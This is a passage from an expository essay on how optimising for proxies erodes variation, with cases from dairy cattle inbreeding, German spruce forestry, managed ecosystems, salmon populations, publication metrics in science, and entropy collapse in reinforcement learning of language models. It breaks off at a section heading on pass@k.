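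Breeding heavily from a few bulls caused measurable damage. One of them, Chief, had over 16,000 daughters, 500,000 granddaughters and 2 million great-granddaughters, according to *A Review of Selected Genes with Known Effects on Performance and Health*. He carried a mutation that does no visible harm in a single copy but kills embryos that inherit two. It had little effect until his descendants began to mate with one another. *Selected Monogenic Genetic Diseases in Holstein Cattle* reports that the mutation has caused an estimated 525,000 miscarriages worldwide and cost the industry $420 million.

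However, *Distribution of Recessive Genetic Defect Carriers in Holstein Friesian Cattle* cites a calculation that Chief's genes increased the value of milk production by $25 billion, about 60 times the cost. That comparison probably overstates Chief's contribution, because without him breeders would have used the next-best bulls and got part of the gain anyway. But even if other bulls would have provided nine-tenths of the benefit, the remaining tenth would be about six times the cost. Breeders can now test for the mutation and avoid mating two carriers.

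Fertility also fell. In the 1960s, 35 to 40 per cent of cows became pregnant within the period breeders measure, but by 2000 only 24 per cent did. Selection for milk lowers fertility directly, as Hill reported, so fertility would have fallen even in a population with plenty of variation. Inbreeding, which writers often blame, also reduces fertility. American breeders added fertility to their main selection index in 2003, and pregnancy rates have since partly recovered, even though inbreeding has continued to rise. This suggests that the main problem was that the proxy left out fertility. The breed still had enough variation in fertility for selection to improve it.

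In 2009 North American breeders adopted genomic selection, which predicts a bull's merit from his DNA, so they no longer have to wait several years to see how much milk his daughters give. *Inbreeding and runs of homozygosity before and after genomic selection* reports that the average age of fathers when their offspring are born has dropped from six years to three. Shorter generations speed up both progress and inbreeding. Breeders measure inbreeding as the chance that an animal's two copies of a gene both come from the same ancestor. This chance, called the inbreeding coefficient, is 25 per cent for a calf of a father–daughter mating if its ancestors were otherwise unrelated.

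| Population | Before genomic selection | Since |
|---|---|---|
| Canadian Holsteins, rise in inbreeding per year | 0.08 points (2000–2010) | 0.23 points (2010–2018) |
| Italian Holsteins, yearly fall in the share of DNA positions where an animal's two copies differ | 0.03 points (1990–2010) | 0.27 points (2010–2024) |

*Trends in genome-wide and region-specific genetic diversity* (Doekes, Veerkamp and colleagues, 2018) reports the same pattern among 6,280 Dutch and Flemish bulls. Inbreeding dipped around 2000, when the breeding programme began to limit how closely related the parents were and changed its breeding goals. After 2010 it rose by 1.8 to 2.8 per cent per generation, depending on how it was measured. At those rates, the bulls would lose variation as fast as a population with only 18 to 28 effective parents.

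By 2025, inbreeding among American Holstein females averaged 10.9 per cent, according to *Inbreeding*, a University of Minnesota Extension podcast, which gives 6.25 per cent as the recommended maximum. The Bullvine, a trade publication, reports 9.99 per cent for young Canadian females in the same year. These percentages depend on the starting date used to measure inbreeding, so the speed of the rise is more informative than the level.

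The geneticist John Cole told Hoard's Dairyman that gains from selecting on an index of many traits still exceed the losses from inbreeding. He added that nobody knows whether performance will decline slowly or crash. So far, selection on a proxy has removed variation in Holsteins, and inbreeding has done real but modest damage. There is no evidence yet of a new problem that the lost variants would have solved.

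Some lost male lines may be recoverable. Dechow, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Reconstitution and modernization of lost Holstein male lineages*, used old semen from a gene bank to revive two that had died out. They fertilised eggs from some of the best modern cows, and 15 calves were born in 2017. A semen company graded the young bulls as average, and few farmers bought their semen. A struggling farmer has little reason to use an average bull for the sake of the breed's future, so the market discourages recovery even where the genetic material survives.

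### German forests

In the late eighteenth century, officials in Prussia and Saxony worried that their states would run out of wood, and they wanted to know how much timber a forest could supply each year without shrinking. Foresters such as Heinrich Cotta and Georg Ludwig Hartig developed tables that predicted the volume of wood from the age of the trees and the quality of the soil. The tables worked best where all the trees were the same species and age, and over the following century foresters replanted large areas to fit them. They replaced beech and oak with rows of Norway spruce and Scots pine, which grew fast and straight and sold well. The political scientist James Scott made this history famous in 1998 as an example of how states simplify what they govern.

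The proxy was first the volume of saleable timber and later the financial return on the land. Neither included the soil, the undergrowth, or the mix of species and ages that would determine which trees survived a drought. Here the proxy reduced variation quite directly, because mixed stands were harder to measure and earned less.

The first planted generation, which took about a century to mature, grew very well, but the evidence that the second failed is weaker than Scott's readers may think. In 1968 the Bavarian forester Richard Plochmann wrote that two or three generations of pure spruce reduced production by 20 to 30 per cent. Spruce could plausibly have caused this, because its needles rot slowly and make the soil more acid. However, villagers had also raked up leaf litter for animal bedding for centuries, which had impoverished many soils before anyone planted spruce on them. The decline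 also did not continue everywhere. Hans Pretzsch and colleagues reported in 2014 that spruce and beech stands on long-term plots in Central Europe were adding volume 10 to 30 per cent faster than in 1960, probably because of a warmer climate, longer growing seasons and nitrogen from polluted air.

The bark-beetle losses are better evidence. The European spruce bark beetle bores into spruces to breed under the bark. A healthy tree can drown the first arrivals in resin, but a tree short of water makes too little. Beetles that get in release a scent that attracts others, and in large enough numbers they can kill healthy spruces too. They rarely breed in beech or oak. After storms and the start of a severe drought in 2018, they spread through one spruce stand after another. In 2020 German foresters felled more than 40 million cubic metres of insect-damaged wood, over half of the timber cut that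 year. According to the 2022 national forest inventory, the area under spruce had shrunk by about 17 per cent in ten years.

A stand of mixed species would have lost its spruces and kept most of its other trees. But the drought alone caused much of the damage. Beech suffered too, and beetles killed spruces even in mountain national parks, where spruce grows naturally. Foresters also planted some spruce stands for reasons other than maximising yield. After the Second World War, they replanted large clear-cuts with spruce because it was cheap and survives on open ground.

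The fourth premise applies here to old forests rather than to tree species. No species was lost, and any nursery can supply beech seedlings, but the owners of the bare slopes in the Harz mountains will wait eighty years for them to grow into an old forest.

Carbon credits create a similar incentive today. They pay for tonnes of carbon stored, and a plantation of one fast-growing species can store carbon quickly in its early decades. The goal requires the carbon to stay in the trees, but the payment does not by itself reward a mixture of species that would be more likely to survive a fire or a pest. Some schemes hold back a share of the credits as insurance against such losses, which protects the buyers but does not make the plantation more varied.

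### Steady yields and fragile ecosystems

Foresters wanted a steady supply of timber as well as a large one. Holling and Meffe (1996), in *Command and Control and the Pathology of Natural Resource Management*, argue that when managers reduce the range of natural variation in an ecosystem, it loses its ability to absorb shocks. They call this pattern a "pathology". In a dry forest, for example, frequent small fires burn off brush and dead wood. If rangers put out every fire, this fuel accumulates until a fire starts that they cannot stop.

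Early success also persuades an agency that its method works, so it cuts research and monitoring and concentrates on efficiency. Meanwhile, people build houses and businesses that depend on continued control. Holling and Meffe propose a "Golden Rule" that managers should keep the critical types and ranges of natural variation in a system. A chapter in the National Academies' *Engineering Within Ecological Constraints* (1996) similarly argues that applying fixed rules to get constant yields of fish, cattle, wood or water gradually wears down a system's resilience, until it breaks down under a disturbance it used to absorb.

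Variation here means how much one quantity, such as the number of fish, changes from year to year, rather than how much individual plants or cows differ from each other. It can shrink even if nothing is selected or lost.

*Allowing variance may enlarge the safe operating space for exploited ecosystems* (Carpenter, Brock and colleagues, 2015) tested the claim in three mathematical models. Each modelled system can settle in a good state or a bad one, separated by a threshold. In each model, an imaginary manager reduces the ups and downs over two to four years.

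The first model represents Lake Mendota in Wisconsin, where phosphorus from sewage and farms feeds algae. The water stays clear while the lake receives less than 1.47 grams of phosphorus per square metre a year. Above 1.84 grams, it turns murky and stays murky. At intermediate loads, phosphorus cycles between the water and the sediment. The manager of a sewage plant offsets recent shocks by releasing slightly more or less phosphorus. Water quality then fluctuates less over periods shorter than about six years and more over longer ones. As a result, the lake leaves its clear state at a lower average phosphorus load than it would without these adjustments.

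In the second model, fishing reduces a population that collapses if it falls too far. When the manager smooths the catch, the population collapses at a lower fishing rate than it would without smoothing. This is partly because smoothing slightly increases the average catch, but the result also holds when the manager smooths only the environmental shocks and leaves the fishing rule alone. The third model is a dry rangeland where grass competes with woody plants. If the manager clears woody plants to keep the grass steady from year to year, the grass disappears at a lower density of cattle than it otherwise would. The opposite policy, which allows larger yearly swings and damps the slow ones, kept the grass high at every cattle density tested.

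Slow swings are more dangerous because bad years then come in a row, and the system has no time to recover. Engineers know a related result for linear systems, in which responses are proportional to shocks, as the waterbed effect. Reducing variance at some speeds of fluctuation raises it at others, so that the total of its logarithms across all speeds stays the same. Suppose the variance is 1 at every speed. Halving it for the faster half of the fluctuations means doubling it for the slower half, so the average rises from 1 to 1.25. Ecosystems aren't linear, and no such exact law holds for them, which is why Carpenter and colleagues needed simulations.

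They also describe ways smoothing could reduce variation among organisms, or managers' knowledge of it. Disturbances can favour different species at different times, so an ecosystem without them may lose the mixture. Managers who never see an unusual year do not learn how the system responds to one. And since fluctuations usually grow as a threshold approaches, suppressing them removes a warning. *Impacts of biodiversity-dependent ecosystem service debts on the safe operating space* adds species loss to a separate model of a harvested ecosystem. Light harvesting was sustainable from every starting point in the basic version, but once species loss reduced the system's productivity, no level of harvesting was safe from every starting point.

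All of this supports Holling and Meffe's mechanism as a possibility, but it doesn't show how often real managers cause a collapse this way. The models also have thresholds built in. Tight control of sewage would be much less risky for a lake that recovered easily from murky water.

### The salmon of Bristol Bay

The best real-world measurement of what variation is worth comes from the sockeye salmon fishery of Bristol Bay in Alaska, which has kept its variation. Sockeye hatch in the rivers and lakes around the bay, grow up at sea and return to breed where they hatched. *Biocomplexity and fisheries sustainability* (Hilborn, Quinn and colleagues, 2003) describes several hundred separate breeding populations, each adapted to its own stream or beach. The populations differ in traits such as when they return and how long they spend in fresh water, so conditions that are bad for some are good for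 others.

In 2010 the ecologist Daniel Schindler and colleagues analysed about five decades of salmon records from the bay, including counts of the fish, their ages and the timing of their runs. They calculated that the total number returning would vary 2.2 times as much from year to year if all the fish belonged to one uniform population. Science News' *Diversified portfolio yields benefit for salmon stocks* reports that managers might then have to close the fishery every two or three years, whereas with the present mixture they should have to do so only once in 20 or 30.

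The arithmetic is the same as for a portfolio of shares. If n equally large populations each fluctuate by the same amount, and any two of them have a correlation of ρ, then the total fluctuates, in proportion to its size, by

√(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

times as much as a single population. With 300 populations and a correlation of 0.2, this is √0.203, or 0.45, which is 2.2 times less. If the populations were perfectly correlated, the factor would be 1 however many there were. Hundreds of populations are useful only because they do not all fail together. They cannot protect the fishery against something that harms every one of them, such as a very bad year across the whole ocean.

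The uniform population is hypothetical, so the calculation has to assume how it would behave. *Synchronization and portfolio performance of threatened salmon* (Moore, McClure and colleagues, 2010) comes closest to a real comparison. It compares Bristol Bay salmon with the threatened Chinook salmon of the Snake River basin in Oregon, Washington and Idaho. Over 40 years, more than 90 per cent of the Snake River populations came to rise and fall more closely together, while the Bristol Bay populations showed no such trend.

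Chinook salmon in California's Sacramento River have lost still more variation. Schindler told InvestigateWest that the river's young Chinook all leave for the sea within a few weeks, while those of Bristol Bay leave over several months. If the Sacramento fish reach the ocean when food is short, most of that year's young die. The Sacramento run collapsed in 2007 and 2008, and managers closed the ocean salmon fishery off California in 2008 and 2009.

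Hatcheries are a plausible cause of fish populations fluctuating together. A hatchery can easily count the young fish it releases, but that count doesn't measure whether the fish differ in ways that would spread the risk. On the Snake River, however, the number of large dams grew over the same decades as hatchery production. Dams block off some spawning streams and make conditions in the rest more alike, so they could have made the populations fluctuate together even without hatcheries.

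## Science steered by publication and citation counts

Universities and funders want reliable new knowledge, but when they fill a post or award a grant, they can rarely judge how much of it a scientist has produced. They therefore rely on proxies, mainly how many papers the scientist has published and how often later papers cite them.

Rewarding scientists for publication and citation counts could inflate the counts, so that a long list of papers means less than it used to. It could also narrow research, so that scientists give up methods and questions that later work will need. As at the car dealership, either can happen without the other. If every scientist split each study into two papers, publication counts would double, but scientists would still study the same questions.

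### Longer lists of papers

Fire and Guestrin (2019), in *Over-optimization of academic publishing metrics*, looked for inflation in these metrics using databases of more than 120 million papers. Publication and citation counts have grown, and so have several factors that make them easier to raise.

| Measure | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Papers in a researcher's first ten years | 1.55 (careers begun in 1950) | 4.05 (careers begun in 2000) |
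| Authors per paper | 1.41 (1900) | 4.51 (2014) |
| Average length in pages | 14.4 (1950) | 8.4 (2014) |
| Papers that cite their own authors' earlier work | 3.67% (1950) | 8.29% (2014) |
| Papers in top-quarter journals | 550,109 (1999) | 1,187,514 (2016) |

By 2016, just over half of all journal papers appeared in journals ranked in the top quarter, so a paper in one no longer distinguishes its author.

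Longer author lists may explain most of the growth in individual output. If three people who each used to write one paper a year put all their names on all three, each person's count triples while the total number of papers stays the same. Daniele Fanelli and Vincent Larivière followed more than 40,000 researchers and divided the credit for each paper among its authors. Counted this way, publication rates had not risen overall in any discipline and had mostly fallen.

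Some of these changes also have innocent causes. Many experiments now need several specialists, and authors can move details into online supplements. Fire and Guestrin conclude that the number of papers is no longer a good metric, which goes further than their data. They show that the counts grew, but they had no independent measure of good science, so they could not check whether the counts had become worse at identifying it.

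Citation counts are a clearer problem when they are used to compare fields. The median 2009 paper on microRNA (short molecules that regulate genes) had 47 citations after five years, while the median paper on block codes (which correct errors in transmitted data) had 2. A university that hires by citations therefore favours some topics over others, whatever the quality of the work. This gives scientists a reason to crowd into heavily cited topics, but it is not evidence that they have done so.

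### How careless methods can spread without cheating

Rewarding output can also change how scientists work. *The natural selection of bad science* (Smaldino and McElreath, 2016) presents a model in which research gets worse even though every scientist is honest.

The model has 100 laboratories, which test hypotheses of which one in ten is true. Each lab has a *power* W, the chance that it gets a positive result when the hypothesis is true, and a level of effort e between 1 and 100. The chance that it gets a positive result when the hypothesis is false is

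α = W / (1 + (1 − W)e)

so more effort means fewer false positives. But careful work is slow. In each period, a lab starts a new study with probability

h = 1 − 0.2 log₁₀ e

In the model, journals publish every positive result on a new hypothesis and no negative ones. At the end of each period, the model draws ten labs at random and closes the oldest of them. It then draws ten again and copies the one that has earned the most credit from its papers. The new lab inherits the copied lab's level of effort, occasionally with a small random change.

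All the labs start with an effort of 75. If power stays at 0.8, the formulas give these results for labs that test only new hypotheses:

| Effort | False positive rate | Papers per 100 periods | Share of papers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75 | 5% | 7.8 | 36% |
| 15 | 20% | 20 | 69% |
| 1 | 67% | 68 | 88% |

In this model, the lab that puts in the least effort publishes almost nine times as much as the most careful one. It also finds more real effects, 8 per 100 periods compared with the careful lab's 5, but it publishes them among 60 false ones, and nobody can tell which are which. Because the model copies the labs with the most credit, effort falls each generation until it reaches the minimum, even if no lab intends or notices it.

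Smaldino and McElreath then let labs repeat each other's studies. A lab whose result failed to replicate lost 100 times what it had gained by publishing it. Even when half of all studies were replications, effort still fell to its minimum, though more slowly. Some careless labs always escaped checking, and these labs had the most credit.

Kohrt, Smaldino and colleagues (2023), in *Replication of the natural selection of bad science*, rebuilt Smaldino and McElreath's model from its written description. The main result held, but they found a programming error in the part that lets labs' replication rates evolve. In the corrected version, replications first come to make up nearly all studies, because journals in the model accept every replication and a careless one is quick to do. Once effort has fallen far enough, labs gain more from careless new findings, and replication declines again. Smaldino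 and McElreath published a correction that leaves their conclusion unchanged.

The real-world evidence is more limited. Smaldino and McElreath collected 44 reviews of statistical power in the social and behavioural sciences, covering papers from 1960 to 2011. On average, studies had a 24 per cent chance of detecting a small effect. Average power neither improved nor worsened over the five decades, although statisticians complained about it throughout. This could be because selection had already pushed power as low as journals would tolerate, or because researchers kept doing what their teachers did.

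The model also assumes that journals never publish a negative result on a new hypothesis, which has become less true. *Open science and modified funding lotteries can impede the natural selection* points to registered reports, in which a journal reviews a study's plan and agrees to publish the results whatever they are.

Careful methods disappear in this model, so it describes a loss of variation as well as an inflated count. However, new labs keep differing slightly in effort, so careful methods could spread again if the rewards changed. The model doesn't include topics or rival theories, so a claim that science narrows to fewer of them needs a different argument.

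### Why a research community needs rival approaches

Careful methods are useful at any time. A rival theory that looks worse than the leading one today may still turn out to be right, so a scientific community can have reason to keep people working on it even if hardly anyone believes it.

The philosopher Philip Kitcher made this point in 1990 with simple models of how scientists divide their labour. Suppose that ten scientists face two theories, exactly one of which is true. Theory A has a 60 per cent chance of being true and theory B has 40 per cent. If n people work on the true theory, they manage to establish it with probability n/(n + 2), so each extra person helps less than the one before. If all ten work on A, the chance of success is

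0.6 × 10/12 = 0.50

If six work on A and four on B, it is

0.6 × 6/8 + 0.4 × 4/6 ≈ 0.72

Scientists who each pursued the theory they thought more likely would all choose A, and the community would do worse for it.

Kitcher argued that ambition can solve this problem. If the credit goes to whoever establishes the true theory, each of ten people working on A has a 5 per cent chance of getting it. The first to switch to B would have a 13 per cent chance. People who wanted the credit would keep switching until the groups were close to the best split. A prize for being first can therefore keep research varied by making a neglected theory more attractive, much as being rare protects some genes from selection. Citations can instead draw people to crowded topics, where more readers might cite their papers.

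Variety can also disappear because scientists learn from each other too quickly, as happened in March's model of an organisation. Kevin Zollman, another philosopher, studied this with a model of doctors who choose between two treatments. They all know that the old one cures half of all patients, but not that the new one is slightly better. Each doctor starts with a random opinion of the new treatment, uses whichever treatment seems better, and learns from the results of the colleagues they are connected to. Only doctors who use the new treatment produce information about it, so if every doctor comes to think it is worse, they all stop using it and never find out they were wrong.

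An unlucky run early on can put all the doctors off the new treatment at once if everyone sees every result. If they form a ring instead and each hears only from two neighbours, the unlucky results spread slowly, and somebody usually keeps using the new treatment long enough to show that it works. In Zollman's simulations, the rings took longer to agree but more often agreed on the right answer.

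Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor (2015), in *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?*, found that this result appears only when learning is hard, with few researchers, small studies and a tiny difference between the treatments. If the new treatment cures 50.1 per cent of patients, a trial on 1,000 people will cure fewer than half of them about 46 per cent of the time, so misleading results are common. If it cures 55 per cent, that happens less than once in 1,000 trials, and doctors who share all their results will learn the truth sooner. In the preprint, Rosenstock and colleagues called reducing communication "a robustly poor recommendation". Someone still has to keep testing the less popular option, but keeping scientists ignorant of each other's work is only one way to arrange that, and it can slow learning.

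*A Social Psychological Model of Scientific Practices* uses the claim that stress causes stomach ulcers as an example of an error that became received wisdom. Some doctors had suspected bacteria, but in 1954 the American doctor Eddy Palmer examined samples from more than 1,000 patients and found none, probably because his stain did not show them well. Most researchers dropped the idea until the early 1980s, when Barry Marshall and Robin Warren in Australia found the bacterium that causes most ulcers. Research had almost lost an idea that medicine later needed. The idea was easy to revive because old reports of stomach bacteria were still in libraries, but patients had gone without the right treatment for decades. Publication counts had little to do with this loss, since one widely trusted but misleading result was enough to cause it.

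### Large fields with a fixed canon

Chu and Evans (2021) argue in *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science* that rewarding quantity can hold back new ideas by producing too many papers. Readers who cannot keep up fall back on the famous papers they already know, and authors tie their work to those papers to get it published and read. New ideas also compete with one another, so none gets enough attention to spread.

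They tested this on 90.6 million papers published from 1960 to 2014 in 241 subjects, with 1.8 billion citations. For each subject, they compared the ranking of the 50 most-cited papers in one year with their ranking a year later. When a subject published 1,000 papers a year, the correlation between the two rankings was 0.25, so the order changed a great deal. At 100,000 papers a year, the correlation was 0.74. In electrical and electronic engineering, the top 0.1 per cent of papers received 1.5 per cent of citations when the field published about 10,000 papers a year, and 5.7 per cent when it published 100,000. Over the same growth, the less-cited half of papers went from receiving 43.7 per cent of citations to slightly above 20 per cent.

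Large fields also tend to be old, and a field may settle on a canon as it matures, however many papers it publishes. In *Supplementary Information for Slowed Canonical Progress in Large Fields of Science*, Chu and Evans separated size from age. Within a subject, a tenfold increase in papers was associated with a rise of 0.09 in the correlation, about the same as 15 years of ageing. Without adjusting for subject and year, the rise is about 0.25, so only about a third of it remains after the adjustment. They also followed individual authors in electrical engineering and found that the same person cited the top papers slightly more often when the field was larger.

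Part of the remaining difference between small and large fields may be statistical. In a small field, the fiftieth most-cited paper may get only a few citations a year, so chance alone will change its rank. In a large field, the fiftieth paper gets many more, so its rank is steadier even if readers behave the same way.

Their measure of *disruption* has a similar weakness. A paper counts as disruptive if later papers tend to cite it without citing the older work it built on. The share of disruptive papers fell from 49 per cent in fields with 1,000 papers a year to 13 per cent in fields with 100,000. But reference lists have grown longer, as Fire and Guestrin also found, and a longer list is more likely to include the older work, which lowers the score even if the ideas are just as original.

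A field can also keep citing the same papers while studying a wide range of topics. The same paper has been the most cited in molecular biology every year since 1982. It describes a method for measuring protein that biologists use in all kinds of studies. Chu and Evans concede that nobody would call molecular biology stagnant over those years. They have good evidence that attention within large fields is concentrated, but much weaker evidence that research itself has narrowed.

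### Do AI tools narrow research?

Artificial intelligence offers a more direct test, because it raises scientists' output and researchers can measure which topics its users choose. *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) examined 41.3 million papers from 1980 to 2025 in six natural sciences. A language model identified 310,957 of them, or 0.75 per cent, as using AI. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers a year as those who did not and received nearly five times as many citations. Junior scientists who used AI became project leaders 1.37 years sooner than those who did not.

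Hao and colleagues measured the range of topics with another model, which places each paper at a point in a 768-dimensional space, with papers on similar subjects close together. They drew 1,000 AI papers and 1,000 others from the same discipline, measured how far the most distant paper in each sample lay from the sample's centre, and repeated this 1,000 times. The typical distance was 4.63 per cent shorter for AI papers. AI papers were also less evenly spread over topics, and they covered a narrower range in more than 70 per cent of some 200 subfields. *When AI Meets Science* (Castro-Torres, Giner-Miguelez and Crosas, 2026) analysed 227 million works, separating those that use AI from those that only discuss it, and also found AI-based research concentrated in fewer topics.

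Hao and colleagues describe their result as AI shrinking the range of topics that scientists study, but they measured a difference between two groups of papers rather than a decline over time. Adding a narrow group of papers narrows the literature only if their authors would otherwise have worked on something more unusual. Papers that share any one method, such as electron microscopy, might also cover less ground than papers in general.

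Studies that follow all papers over time have found different results. In *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science*, Bekkerman, Li and colleagues (2026) compared the full texts of 2.5 million papers from 2015 to 2025. They drew random pairs of papers from each year and measured how much their technical terms differed, from 0 (identical) to 1 (nothing in common).

- In physics and mathematics, the average distance hardly changed.
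- In computer science it fell almost in a straight line, as researchers gathered around deep learning. The fall began well before chatbots and has slowed slightly since 2021.
- In the health and life sciences it seemed to fall sharply after 2022, but most of the fall came from standard passages about licences, data and authors' roles. When Bekkerman and colleagues removed 105 such phrases, most of it disappeared.

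The false alarm in medicine is a reason to be cautious about other measures based on text. *The continuing evolution of publishing in the biological sciences* reports that the similarity in wording between one year's biology abstracts and the next year's has risen by about 0.2 per cent a year. This could mean that biology is changing more slowly, or that abstracts follow a more standard form. The comparison does not measure how varied the papers are within a year.

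Bekkerman and colleagues' average, like the index of crop diversity, barely responds to rare items. Their results are therefore good evidence against a general narrowing in physics and mathematics, but not against the loss of rare lines of research.

AlphaFold is one AI tool that clearly widened research. The Google DeepMind system predicts a protein's shape from its sequence, and its makers released predictions for nearly all known proteins. Hill and Stein (2026), in *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*, compared proteins that had no known structure before AlphaFold with proteins that did. Basic research on the first group rose by 15 to 40 per cent relative to the second, so biologists moved towards proteins they had neglected. Early drug development has not yet made the same shift.

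AlphaFold supplied information where there had been none, and its effect fits the explanation that Hao and colleagues favour for their own result. Most AI tools need plenty of data, so they draw researchers to topics that already have it. Hao and colleagues found that the use of AI in a topic was related to the amount of available data, but had almost no relation to the topic's popularity, earlier impact or funding.

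### Rewards or other causes?

Even if the availability of data explains which topics AI users choose, rewards may still explain why so many scientists follow them. AI papers receive almost twice as many citations a year as others, a strong incentive for anyone whose job depends on citations. But research could also become concentrated if nobody counted papers or citations. As a field answers its easier questions, the remaining ones may need expensive instruments and large shared datasets, and scientists who need the same telescope will tend to study what it can observe. Chu and Evans cite evidence that a given amount of progress now takes far more effort and money than it used to. A government that spends most of its research budget on one disease will also concentrate research on that disease, even if it ignores publication counts.

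Observational studies cannot easily separate these causes, because scientists choose their own topics and tools. Those who took up AI early may already have been more ambitious or had better-equipped labs. Hao and colleagues compared scientists with similar early careers and still found the advantage, but they acknowledge that they cannot fully establish cause. Chu and Evans say the same of their results. The effect of the reward system is even harder to isolate, because nearly every field came to use publication counts during the same decades that science grew and moved online and research teams became larger.

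Neither Chu and Evans nor Hao and colleagues compared places with different rewards, so their results cannot show how much variety science would have kept if nobody had counted papers. A better test would compare similar universities or countries that began rewarding publication with money at different times, and measure the range of topics in each before and after.

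## How training narrows what a language model does

Researchers can see how training changes a language model by keeping a copy from before training, training another copy, and giving both the same questions. Any difference between the answers then comes from the training. Nobody can do the same for science, because that would mean rerunning a decade of research with different rewards.

This section is about *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*, in which a developer gives the model problems that a computer can check, such as a maths problem with a known answer or a program that has to pass a set of tests. The model makes several attempts at each problem, and the computer scores each attempt 1 or 0. Training software then adjusts the model to make attempts that scored above the average more likely and the others less likely. The model's *policy*, the probabilities with which it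 chooses its answers, is the population that this process selects from.

A correct final answer is a good proxy for what the developer wants. But checking it doesn't measure how the model found the answer, or how many other ways it could have done so.

### Eight answers to one question

In GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), a widely used method, the push on each answer is

A = (r − r̄)/s

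where r is the answer's score, and r̄ and s are the mean and standard deviation of the scores in its group. For a group of eight answers, this gives:

| Right answers | Push on each right answer | Push on each wrong answer | Variance of the scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 8 | – | 0 | 0 |
| 1 of 8 | +2.65 | −0.38 | 0.11 |
| 4 of 8 | +1 | −1 | 0.25 |
| 7 of 8 | +0.38 | −2.65 | 0.11 |
| 8 of 8 | 0 | – | 0 |

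If all eight answers are right, or all eight are wrong, each one scores exactly the average, so the model learns nothing from them. This is true even if one of the wrong answers contained only one mistake.

Leng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *MMR1*, proved a general version of this for a simpler method that does not divide by s. On average, one training step on a question raises the expected score by at least

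(ηc/4) × Var(r)

where η is the size of the step and c is a positive constant. The proof requires small steps and a smooth relationship between the model's parameters and its expected score. It also assumes that the squared slope of that relationship is at least c times the variance. This last assumption does much of the work, because it rules out cases where the scores vary but no small change to the model would improve them. Leng and colleagues extended the result to GRPO with some corrections, and then designed a training scheme that favours questions on which the model is sometimes right and sometimes wrong.

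Reflection AI used a similar rule to predict how its model Beam would change during the part of its training that dealt with helpfulness, accuracy and safety. If R is the average reward and σ is the standard deviation of rewards within a group,

dR/dt = κσ

where κ is a constant that depends on the training set-up. The equation contains the standard deviation, and not the variance as in Fisher's theorem, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation.

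As the answers come to score alike, σ shrinks and progress stops. It stops near a ceiling that depends on *pass@k*, the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct. If the model has a 1 per cent chance of solving a problem on each attempt, pass@8 is 1 − 0.99⁸, or about 8 per cent, and pass@128 is about 72 per cent. A problem on which every attempt in the group fails produces no spread in the scores, so the model cannot learn from it directly. (It may still become solvable as the model practises on other problems.)

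Reflection AI estimated κ from a single training run and measured the spread before reinforcement learning began. Across 318 runs, the correlation between predicted and actual gains was 0.79, compared with 0.46 for predictions from the pass@k ceiling alone.

The company also had to add variation by hand. It wanted Beam to admit when it did not know a fact, but Beam almost never did, and reinforcement learning cannot reward an answer that never appears. So the company first trained Beam to imitate a set of examples, about two-thirds of which were admissions of ignorance. For the reinforcement learning that followed, the company discarded questions on which all 16 trial answers earned the same reward.

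### How far the comparison with natural selection goes

In the replicator equation, a type's share grows at a rate equal to its advantage over the average. *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* (Hwang and Hwang, 2026) explains that when a model chooses from a fixed list of answers, a form of training called the natural policy gradient follows this equation exactly. The ordinary gradient, which most developers use, multiplies the adjustment to each answer by that answer's current probability, which favours answers that are already common.

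Suppose a model gives a right answer by method A half the time, a right answer by method B 10 per cent of the time, and a wrong answer otherwise. Under the replicator equation, A and B grow at the same proportional rate, so A stays five times as common as B. Under the ordinary gradient, A's proportional growth rate is at first six times B's, although the two methods are equally correct. Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, proved that the gap between two such methods always widens in a simple model where training only changes how often each of several fixed policies appears.

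Chance adds to the effect. If a correct method has a 1 per cent probability, it appears in only about one in 13 groups of eight answers, and training does not directly reinforce it in the others. *Beyond Mode-Seeking RL* (Ahmadi, Parthasarathi and Cui, 2026) describes this feedback in diffusion language models, which write by filling in blanks rather than from left to right. A path that the model happens to sample slightly more often early on gets more reinforcement, so the model samples it still more often.

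All of a language model's answers also depend on the same parameters, so reinforcing one answer changes others, unlike in a population of separate types. In *Steepest Paths First*, Lin, Fang and Yan (2026) trained a small model, Qwen3-0.6B, on maths problems. Its average answer grew from 585 tokens (pieces of text) to about 960 within ten training steps. Selection alone should have made answers shorter, because for any given problem the longer ones were slightly less likely to be right. Lin and colleagues traced the growth to a few directions in which a tiny change to the parameters has an unusually large effect on the output. The ordinary gradient favours these directions, and in this model they led to longer answers.

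### Trading entropy for accuracy

Researchers usually track how varied a language model's output is by its *entropy*, which measures how evenly the model spreads probability over the possible next tokens. They usually report the average over the tokens the model writes, which is zero if the model always has only one possible next token. In *Understanding and Preventing Entropy Collapse in RLVR with On-Policy Entropy Flow Optimization*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a maths model with 7 billion parameters. Its entropy started at about 0.25, roughly that of a choice between two tokens with probabilities of 93 and 7 per cent. It dropped sharply within 50 training steps and was soon near zero.

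This drop, known as *entropy collapse*, is common. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, trained 11 open models from four families with three different algorithms. In the first 200 steps, about a twelfth of the training, the models lost 73 per cent of their entropy and made 76 per cent of their eventual gain in performance. The relationship between the two fitted the formula

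R = −a × eᴴ + b

where R is performance, H is entropy, and a and b are constants estimated from the data. *From Trial-and-Error to Improvement* (2025) interprets a as the rate at which a model converts entropy into performance. When H reaches zero, eᴴ is 1 and performance is b − a, which is the most that this kind of training can achieve if the formula holds. At low entropies, the curve is almost a straight line. A model that starts at 0.25 and loses 73 per cent of its entropy makes about 75 per cent of its possible gain.

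The entropy falls because models are usually more confident in their right answers than in their wrong ones. Making an already likely answer more likely concentrates the probability, while making a likely wrong answer less likely spreads it out. Both effects occur in every group that contains right and wrong answers, but *Addressing Performance Saturation for LLM RL via Precise Entropy Curve Control* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that the first is stronger.

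### The dispute over pass@k

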